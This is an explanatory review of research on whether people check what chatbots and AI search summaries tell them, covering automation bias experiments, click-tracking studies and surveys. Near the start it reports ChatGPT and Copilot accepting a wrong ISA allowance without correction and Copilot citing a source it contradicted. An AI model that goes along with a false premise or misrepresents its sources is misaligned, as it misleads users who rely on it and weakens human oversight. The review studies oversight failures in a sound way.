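# Do ordinary people check what AI systems tell them?

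## What counts as checking an AI answer, and how is it measured?

Checking an AI answer, which researchers also call verification, means seeking evidence about whether the answer is right before relying on it. More than a billion people now use chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many read AI summaries, the machine-written answers that Google and other search engines show above their ordinary results. Some of these answers are wrong. The companies behind them advise users to check, and many safety rules depend on someone doing so. A rule may depend on a doctor to reject a mistaken diagnosis, or on a programmer to read each permission prompt (a request to approve the next step) from an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running commands. Giving a person the job of noticing and stopping an AI system's errors is called human oversight. Whether it works depends on how often people check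 and how many errors they find when they do, and both are hard to measure.

In Britain an adult can put up to £20,000 a year into an individual savings account, or ISA, and pay no tax on the returns. The consumer organisation Which? asked several AI tools how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", a deliberate mistake. Neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the figure, and both gave advice that could lead a saver to pay in more than the tax rules allow.

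A saver who got that advice could catch the problem by remembering the limit, asking the chatbot whether it is sure, opening a source it cites, looking up the allowance on the government's website, or ringing an accountant. All of these are checks, but some are more useful than others. Relying on memory takes little effort but helps only people who already know the answer. A follow-up question goes back to the system that made the mistake. A cited source is better evidence if she reads it, because the chatbot's answer may not match it. Which? found that Copilot, answering a travel question, listed Which? as a source but gave advice that differed from what Which? recommends.

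Finding an answer plausible does not count as checking it, though the two can be hard to tell apart. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) observed 22 people in Germany who thought aloud while answering health questions with a search engine and a chatbot side by side. One accepted a chatbot answer because it "sounds logical". Another compared an article on melatonin with her own experience of the drug. Only the second person used evidence beyond the text itself, however weak.

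### Trust, reliance and error

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, which means acting on or adopting the system's output, whatever the person feels about it. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define reliance as behaviour because people rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. A September 2025 Which? survey found that around half of British AI users trusted the information they got to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, but this is little evidence of how many of them acted on a wrong answer.

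Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and found no detectable link between how much they trusted chatbots and how strongly they agreed that they double-check. The correlation was .01, with a 95% confidence interval from −.15 to .17. After Pyae dropped five respondents who had given the same reply to every item, it was −.12, with an interval reaching to −.28. The survey used only one item to measure trust and one to measure checking, and noisy measures can hide weak relationships. Users who trust chatbots more may well check somewhat less, but the results make it unlikely that they check far less, at least by their own account.

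Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission and commission. A saver who pays in more than the limit because the chatbot did not flag her wrong figure has made an omission error. If the chatbot had wrongly given the limit as £25,000 and she had acted on that, she would have made a commission error. Automation bias is one of several explanations for overreliance. A person can also accept a wrong answer because she has no means of knowing better, or because the matter is too trivial to look up. Designers usually hope for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand.

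### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing

An answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts it or rejects it, which gives four outcomes:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI answer is wrong | Overreliance | Error caught |

The acceptance rate is the sum of the left-hand column, so it combines the best outcome with the worst. A user who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will have a similar acceptance rate to an expert who examines every answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same criticism of research practice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not by itself show whether people were right to agree.

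The acceptance rate is a poor measure of how well a user catches wrong answers. Suppose a user receives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and accepts 95. If the five she rejected were all wrong, her detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that a person notices and does not accept) is 5 out of 10, or 50%. If all five were right, her detection rate is zero, although her acceptance rate is still 95%.

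If people reject R of N answers, and W of the N are wrong, the number of errors they caught is between max(0, R − (N − W)) and min(R, W). Dividing both limits by W gives the range of possible detection rates, which can't be calculated without knowing W. For example, five rejections out of 100 answers could include every error if only five answers were wrong, but at most 10% of the errors if 50 were wrong.

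To measure checking, someone other than the user has to know which answers are wrong. An expert could grade 100 answers afterwards, but that is slow, and if the system errs once in a hundred answers, there would be only one case to learn from. Researchers or auditors usually solve this by inserting mistakes on purpose, called planted errors, to see whether people notice them.

An AI answer can be partly right, and a user might sensibly accept only part of it. When a Which? writer asked the British government's chatbot about tax for landlords, it gave the correct £1,000 tax-free allowance and the correct registration deadline of 5 October, but left out that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses. Experimenters mostly avoid this difficulty by asking questions with one correct answer, which makes scoring simpler but the task less like ordinary use.

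### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest way to find out whether people check is to ask them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly and gave them a list of seven possible steps for checking, from looking the matter up online to asking someone with expertise. Of these adults, 94.7% said they checked some of the time, a category that could include both people who look up nearly everything and people who hardly ever do. Giving respondents a list also reminds them of steps they might not have thought of otherwise.

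Another worry is that people tend to report what sounds responsible. The best recent evidence comes from a related question, how people use chatbots for personal matters. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people about this, then had a language model sort the chat histories they donated. Only 12 had correctly named their most frequent use. Participants tended to overstate the uses that left the judgement to them, such as weighing different perspectives, and understate how often they asked the AI to decide. Some of the gap may come from the sorting, although 92% of participants agreed afterwards that the results reflected their use. Participants did not report on checking, but people like to think they check, so their reports of it are probably no more accurate.

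Surveys also rely on memory, which can fail, and respondents can't report what they never noticed. California Healthline's *Patients Often Use ‘Suboptimal’ Techniques to Search for Health Information Online* summarises an experiment from 2002, long before chatbots, in which few people noticed and remembered which websites their health information had come from.

Still, researchers can learn some things only by asking people, including misunderstandings that a log of clicks would not show. In one of the eight interviews that Warren and colleagues held before their survey, a 23-year-old said she would take a "high confidence" label to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she would not need to.

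The second kind of evidence is behavioural records, which show what people did on screen rather than what they say they did. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and recorded the students' cursor movements. They treated hovering over a reference as light inspection and clicking on it as deep verification, and found both uncommon. But a click does not show that someone checked the answer, because people also open links out of curiosity or to read more about something they already believe, and they may close the page before reaching the relevant line. Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that cursor movements may be an incomplete measure of attention.

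The opposite error, missing a check because it leaves no click, is at least as common. In the German study, Mayerhofer and colleagues recorded participants' spoken thoughts as well as their screens. In 22 of 88 tasks, people compared what they found with what they already knew or believed, which a browser log would not have recorded. A log would also miss a call to a pharmacist or a search on another device. But having people think aloud limits a study to a few participants and may make them more deliberate than usual. Coding the transcripts also requires judgement. Two people coding the same transcript for search tactics of all kinds reached an agreement score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect, even after several rounds of refining the definitions.

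Even a complete record of the clicks a user makes to check an answer would not show whether the answer was wrong or whether the user found out. Across those 88 tasks, the correlation between using at least one checking tactic and ending on the right answer was only 0.03.

Experiments with planted errors can provide data for all four boxes of the table. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. For each participant, three randomly chosen answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, use a web search button or go anywhere else online. The researchers recorded agreement with the chatbot separately from accuracy, because with four options a person could reject the chatbot's wrong answer and then pick a different wrong one.

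Yazan and colleagues also combined planted errors with a behavioural record. Their participants installed a browser extension that logged every page they opened, though not what they did there. Participants knew about the extension and could delete entries from its log, so the record is incomplete, but it is better than just asking people afterwards whether they had looked elsewhere, as earlier experimenters often did.

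Such an experiment cannot show how often people check answers, or miss errors, at home. A chatbot that is wrong half the time may make people more suspicious than a mostly reliable one would. Yazan and colleagues also picked questions that both chatbots and search engines tend to get wrong, and after each one they asked which option the chatbot had chosen, which kept attention on its answer. Low stakes could instead make people less careful, since participants stood to gain £0.10 a question and had no savings at risk. California Healthline reported that the researchers behind the 2002 experiment raised the same doubt about their own results, saying patients might look harder for signs of quality when they had more at stake. Nobody can say in general which of these distortions is larger, so a detection rate from one experiment is best taken to apply only to the errors and conditions it tested.

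### What people would have answered alone

An experiment needs a baseline without AI to show how many mistakes the AI caused. Suppose that 60 of 100 people end up wrong after a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. If only 20 of 100 similar people get the question wrong without the chatbot, its answer caused many of the errors. If 55 do, it caused few, and most of those who accepted the wrong answer would have been wrong anyway.

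One way to get a baseline is to have each person answer before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this at least in part. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible combinations, and researchers disagree about how to score them. If someone is wrong at first, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, the older scoring method counts this as overreliance. A newer method excludes this case, along with every other case in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, because agreeing with the AI may not mean relying on it. Both methods count it against users when they start with the right answer but switch to a wrong one after getting wrong advice.

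A first answer can be little more than a guess. Mayerhofer and colleagues asked participants whether traction helps low back pain. According to a systematic review of the clinical evidence, it does not. Before searching, 59% of participants answered correctly, and afterwards 14% did. The question was yes-or-no, and participants had rated their initial confidence at about 2 on a 7-point scale, so the 59% was close to what guessing would produce. Most participants had also used web search along with the chatbot, so the drop cannot be attributed to either.

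Asking people for a first answer may also change their behaviour, since few people write down their own view before they consult a chatbot, and those who do may defend it harder. Experimenters can instead randomly assign a separate group to work without AI. This does not affect how the AI group behaves, but it shows only the average effect, not which individuals the AI misled. Experimenters must also decide what the group without AI may use. For most everyday questions, people without a chatbot would realistically use a search engine, so making the group answer from memory will make the chatbot look better than it should.

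Some researchers judge reliance against a baseline, the answer the person would have reached alone. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over-reliance as following advice that is worse than that answer. This is a reasonable standard for the saver deciding whether to use a chatbot. A hospital or company that counts on a person to stop errors needs the plain detection rate, because a wrong answer that gets past the reviewer does the same harm whatever the reviewer would have thought alone. The baseline still helps explain why the reviewer missed the error, since someone who would have made the same mistake unaided may lack the knowledge to catch it, and a reminder to be careful won't provide that knowledge.

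## What did earlier automation show about people catching errors?

People were checking machines in factories, cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots existed. Engineers usually automate a task because they think people do it badly, and they leave people whatever they can't work out how to automate. That often means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes both harder. She was writing mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft.

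People are bad at watching for rare faults. Citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

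Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice. An operator who used to adjust the plant smoothly may, after years of only monitoring it, overcorrect and make the fault worse. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

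Bainbridge saw a further problem when a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task. The operator can't follow every decision as the computer makes it and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if the operator's judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it may also be too poor to assess them. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer too.

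*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on scattered studies and gives no figure for how many faults operators miss. Researchers had to make automation fail on purpose to measure that.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

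*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the fullest account. Each student faced 100 events, with or without an automated aid. The aid was right on 88 events, gave no prompt on six that needed a response, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without the aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct readings were on the same screen. One student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

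On average, these students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was really 94% reliable. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of .66. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports Skitka's interpretation that people treat the computer as a teammate and make less effort, as they do when they share work with other people. She also thought that people defer to computers as authorities.

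Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it, because the aid was right much more often than it was wrong.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, though they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. This difference between what they said and what they did is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how they check.

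In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested a second crew member, an instruction that students must verify the aid's recommendations, and the word "Verify" printed beside each recommendation. None of these significantly reduced either kind of error. Explaining to students how automation leads people into errors of omission and commission reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. The second crew member had multiplication problems to do at the same time, so a colleague with nothing else to do might still have helped.

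Holding people accountable had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for other parts of the task did not help in the same way. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held airline pilots accountable and found no significant effect. When they reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though this may only mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check. Pilots in that experiment also tended to remember seeing evidence that they had expected but that had not been there.

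### Medical students and prescription alerts

The same problem arises with hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, a setting closer to everyday work. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for them. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

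For three patients the software gave no alerts. For another three it flagged the unsafe medicine, and for the remaining three it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one. Students could check a standard drug reference inside the software at any time. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always double-check and to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

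| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without the alert software, students caught about half of the planted errors. When they used the software and it missed an error, they caught the error only 22% of the time. False alerts led them to withhold a safe medicine in nearly two-thirds of cases.

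As in the flight simulator, the software could still be worth having. Students prescribed unsafe medicines 28.7 percentage points more often when the software failed to flag them than when they had no software, and 69.5 points more often than when it flagged them. If students always responded this way, the software would reduce unsafe prescriptions as long as it flagged more than about 41% of unsafe medicines (28.7 ÷ 69.5 = 0.41). This calculation leaves out the harm from withholding medicines that patients need.

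Lyell and colleagues expected interruptions and longer, more complicated cases to make students rely more on the alerts, but neither did. The researchers suspect that the complicated cases weren't hard enough to matter, because students missed about half of the errors in the simple ones too. The experiment was also limited because the participants had little experience of prescribing and no real patient was at risk. In addition, the software missed an error and raised a false alert in the same case, so a student who had just dealt with the false alert may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking. The 22% may not apply to software that misses an error without raising a false alert.

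In a follow-up, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that when participants had alerts, they spent a smaller share of their time viewing the information they needed to check a prescription. When the alerts were wrong, participants who checked less made more errors.

### How general is the problem?

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on health care, and estimated that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if 40% of doctors would get a case wrong unaided, about 50% would get it wrong after bad advice. The prescribing experiment found a larger relative increase of 58%, from 49.1% to 77.8%.

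A narrower measure counts only people who were right until the computer changed their mind. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* gives a range of 6% to 11% for this, citing Goddard and colleagues.

In one real case, a pharmacy worker entering an order for Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, accepted the heart drug diltiazem in the ordering system. A nurse later noticed that the dispensing cabinet's display did not match the handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, and trusted the display. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the nurse's decision strong automation bias, which means following a system despite knowing of evidence against it. The weak form is failing to look at evidence that is easily available. More time to check might help with the weak form, but the nurse had already found the discrepancy.

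Professionals in ordinary practice sometimes catch more errors than the laboratory results suggest. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors, who had the tracings and were trained to read them, accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, so they caught about three-quarters of the errors. In 10% of cases, patients got drugs they did not need.

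Reviewers disagree about when automation bias occurs. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. But in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. Checking a diagnosis may mean working through the case again, rather than just glancing at a gauge. If they are right, a person with plenty of time and no distractions can still miss errors because checking takes too much thought. But the evidence is patchy, and few of the studies they reviewed reported a significance test against people working without the aid.

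### Why reliable systems get less scrutiny

One explanation is that people check automation less when it rarely fails and they have other work to do. An operator might control one process by hand while a computer monitors another. At first she checks the computer's work often. She rarely finds anything wrong, and each check takes her away from the process that does need her, so she checks less and is looking elsewhere when the computer eventually makes a mistake.

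In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants did two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability switched between high and low, they caught about four in five. When they had no other tasks, they caught nearly all of them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern in medicine, where people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it is usually reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

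People can also look at the right information without paying enough attention to catch an error. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants opened all the information needed to recognize that the automation was wrong, but followed it anyway.

Even without automation, people miss targets more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who keep finding nothing get used to answering "no" and give up each search sooner, sometimes before they reach the target. Some of the misses may also come from pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the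 effect largely disappeared in their task when people could correct their last answer, although Wolfe's group still found it in a simulated baggage search that allowed corrections.

If checking AI answers works the same way, people will catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it improves, though fewer errors may get through overall. In Wolfe's figures, people missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did, so the share of all screens with a missed tool was 3.5% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. Reading an answer is a different task from searching a picture, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many errors chatbot users miss.

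### When people reject the machine

People do not always defer to computers. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This held even for those who had seen it beat a human forecaster.

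Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave people identical advice on questions such as how much a person in a photograph weighed, but told some that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. Participants moved their answers further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice than the general public did, which made them less accurate.

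These results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. But neither experiment shows people checking well. Someone who abandons a system after one bad forecast avoids its later errors but also rejects its good forecasts, which is underreliance.

### What carries over to chatbots

The best-supported result from this research is that people follow wrong advice even after being warned that it may be wrong. A note under a chatbot's answer that it can make mistakes is a weaker warning than the instructions Skitka and Lyell gave, so there is little reason to expect the note to work better. *Black Box Warning* predicts that language models used in medicine will cause doctors to make errors of both omission and commission.

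The half-hour limit on vigilance matters more for a person who approves an AI agent's actions all afternoon than for someone who asks a chatbot one question and reads the reply.

Checking is also harder for chatbot users than it was for Skitka's students, who had accurate gauges on the same screen. Chatbot users usually have to find a reliable source themselves and then understand it. Earlier aids mostly gave short alerts or instructions, while a chatbot can write several confident paragraphs supporting a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

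Feedback on a chatbot's errors can also take longer to arrive. Dietvorst's participants saw how far off the model's forecasts had been, but a saver who follows a chatbot's advice and pays too much into her ISA may not find out for months. Until then, she will count the advice as another good answer.

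## How often do people check search summaries and chatbot answers?

People trusted search engines to put the best answer first long before search engines wrote answers themselves. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they used Google, and secretly reversed the order of the results for some of them. These students still tended to choose links near the top, which Google had ranked lowest. Today an AI summary, which Google calls an AI Overview, often appears at the top of the page.

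The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Six in ten said they read AI search summaries, and another 10% were not sure whether they had read one. About half said they use chatbots.

### What people click when a summary appears

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on one of the largest browsing records. In March 2025, 900 American adults let Pew record the address of every page they visited on a tracked device. They made 68,879 different Google searches. Pew repeated each search in April to see whether it produced a summary, and about 18% did. Pew inferred what people did after each search from the next address in their record.

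When a search page had a summary, people clicked on one of the summary's source links in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a page with a summary (26% of visits, compared with 16%).

The 1% leaves out some checks, so it can't be read as the share of summaries that people check. A saver who doubts a summary's figure for the ISA allowance might ignore the cited sources and open the government's website from the ordinary results. Pew would usually count her visit in the 8%. If she typed a new search, or went straight to a site she already knew, her visit would fall in the 65% in which people neither clicked a listed link nor ended their session.

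Pew also matched clicks against only the first three sources in each summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) notes that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". Pew collected the summaries weeks after the searches, so some of the sources may have changed by then. If a source had disappeared, a click on it would look like a visit to an unrelated site.

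On the other hand, some of the clicks Pew did count were not checks. The 1% figure is good evidence that people rarely open the sources in a summary, but it doesn't measure how often they check whether the summary is right.

Low click rates are also not new or unique to AI. In about two-thirds of the searches Pew recorded, with or without a summary, people either kept using Google or left without clicking on a result. Many of them may have found what they needed on the results page. Search engineers call this "good abandonment", and they try to measure it because clicks alone can mislead them. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a search engine's ranking that increased clicks but reduced the estimated number of good abandonments. A second change had the opposite effect.

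### Do summaries cause people to click less?

Pew's figures don't show whether summaries make people click less, because the searches that produce summaries differ from the ones that don't. Summaries appeared for 8% of one- or two-word searches, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more and 60% of those that began with a question word. A person who types the name of her bank will probably click through to its website, but someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may need only a number and might not have clicked on anything even without a summary.

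Chapekis and colleagues at Pew tried to allow for this using the same data. Their statistical model controlled for the length of each search, whether it was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person clicked in general. People still clicked less and ended their sessions more often when a summary appeared, although the difference in clicks was smaller for longer searches and the difference in ended sessions was smaller for questions. The model could not control for everything that matters, such as how much someone cared about the answer, and Chapekis and colleagues say they can't make causal claims.

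People also seem to vary widely in how likely they are to click. In the model, a person one standard deviation above the mean in the tendency to click had about five times the odds of clicking as a typical person making the same kind of search, so a few people may do much of the clicking.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the causal effect of AI summaries by switching them off for randomly chosen people. In January 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension on their own computers. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI summaries before they appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. Both groups searched for whatever they liked for two weeks while the extension recorded their clicks.

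Google had a summary to show for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the summary made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries were hidden. Those who saw the summary clicked on no outside website in 72% of searches, compared with 54% for the other group. When Google had no summary to show, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen estimated a slightly larger effect, a 39.8% reduction in clicks, and found that links inside the summaries drew only about 8% of all clicks.

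The effect came entirely from summaries at the top of the page. There, a summary roughly halved clicks on the first ordinary result, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. When Google put the summary lower, hiding it made no difference. This fits the older finding about trust in ranking. But Google, not the experimenters, chose where each summary went, and it may put summaries lower for searches in which people want to visit a website anyway.

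These results show that summaries keep people from visiting sources, but not that summaries reduce checking. People in the group without summaries had no AI answer to check and clicked to find an answer. Still, someone who visits a website can see who wrote the page, when, and with what qualifications. In about 18 of every 100 searches with a summary, the summary replaced a visit on which the searcher might have seen this information.

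People who lost the summaries rated Google's results as highly as the control group did and found information just as easily. More than 95% of both groups either noticed no change to their searches or were unsure. These results may mean the summaries add little, as Agarwal and Sen argue. They also suggest that people pay little attention to whether an answer came from a summary or a website, so their recollections of checking summaries may be unreliable.

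Agarwal and Sen recorded far more clicking than Pew. When no summary appeared, people in their control group visited an outside site after half of their searches, compared with 15% of visits in Pew's data. Some of this gap probably comes from Agarwal and Sen's participants, who all used Chrome on a desktop computer and had to browse a lot to qualify. Pew's panel was more representative, and its methods were more likely to miss a click. The relative drop in clicking when a summary appeared was reasonably similar in the two studies (a little under half in Pew's data and 38% in the experiment), but the percentages of searches with a click differ too much to apply either to searchers in general.

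A third group in the experiment had to use Google's AI Mode, which answers every search as a chatbot conversation. They visited an outside site in 30% of conversations, compared with 40% of all searches in the control group. Many of them quit or installed other software to get around AI Mode, so the people who remained may have been unusually happy with it. The 30% also includes conversations in which people were just trying to reach a particular website.

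### What chatbot conversations reveal

Chatbot companies can see what their users type, but not what those users do elsewhere. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. A version of Claude judged whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use, including checking facts.

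In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced something such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In these conversations, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in the others, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. However, they gave more detailed instructions.

Anthropic plots the overall rate of fact-checking in a chart but does not state it in the text, which makes the drop hard to interpret. If users checked facts in 8% of the conversations in which Claude did not produce such work, a drop of 3.7 points would nearly halve the rate, but if they did so in 40%, it would reduce the rate by less than a tenth. The drop implies only that users checked facts in at least 3.7% of those conversations.

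Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking. It also suggests that accuracy may matter less for the layout of an app than for a legal analysis, and that people may test their code or show a draft to a colleague without telling Claude. Transcripts leave out these outside checks, along with anything a user looks up in another tab or already knows. They also don't show whether Claude's answer was right, so a conversation without any fact-checking may have contained nothing to correct.

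The sample also leaves out people who asked one question, read the answer and left, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. Those people might worry a safety regulator most. Users who kept refining their requests were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, but people also have more chances to question it in longer conversations. Some of the checking that does appear in transcripts is users asking Claude about its own answer.

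### What people say they do

In a survey for the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to the original source of news from chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026). The 4% figure has caused some confusion. It comes from the YouGov survey used for the institute's latest *Digital News Report* (2026), which covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, most of them countries. In 27 of these markets, the survey included the question about clicking through, for people who get news from chatbots, search engines or social media.

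The marketing news site PPC Land misreported the 4% as a share of chatbot users. The Decoder, an AI news site, correctly described it as a share of all respondents, but under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources". Only 9% of respondents in those 27 markets used chatbots for news, so the 4% is a little under half of the people who could have clicked. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) gives the exact share of chatbot news users who click through as 42%, compared with 44% for search and 36% for social media.

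People who get news from chatbots therefore say they click through about as often as people who get it from search engines. In *How people are using AI chatbots for news*, a Reuters Institute podcast about the findings, the report's co-author Amy Ross Arguedas says the 4% is low largely because so few people use chatbots for news. The share of users who say they always or often click through ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

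The 42% doesn't measure checking either, since 51% of people who click through from chatbots said they do it to get more detail. They were more likely than search or social media users to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source, but by at most nine percentage points. People who get news from chatbots are also unusually interested in news, so they may check more than someone who asks about a recipe. A third of them said they ask a chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which is a check on the source and not on the chatbot.

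Other researchers have asked people directly whether they check. Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people, recruited through an online research platform, how they look for health information. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for this, 12 (19%) had cross-checked what they were told and 30 (48%) had followed the advice. Because so few people had used chatbots this way, the true rate of cross-checking among similar users could plausibly be from about 11% to 30%.

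The respondents cross-checked and followed information from search engines, health websites, forums and social media more often than information from chatbots. They may have checked chatbots less because people don't check advice they don't intend to follow, in which case a low rate of checking could partly reflect caution. The published totals do not show how many of the 30 respondents who followed a chatbot's advice had checked it first, which would be more useful to know.

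*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, from December 2024 to January 2025. Five had never used a chatbot. Of the rest, 38% said they always verify the information they get, 51% said they verify it selectively and 11% said they never do. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. Their questionnaire included an example of a false chatbot answer, which could have encouraged people to present themselves as careful.

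Some respondents who said they always verify also admitted accepting chatbot summaries without question. Others described a rule that would miss many errors. One said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", but chatbots' mistakes often sound as clear and reasonable as their correct answers.

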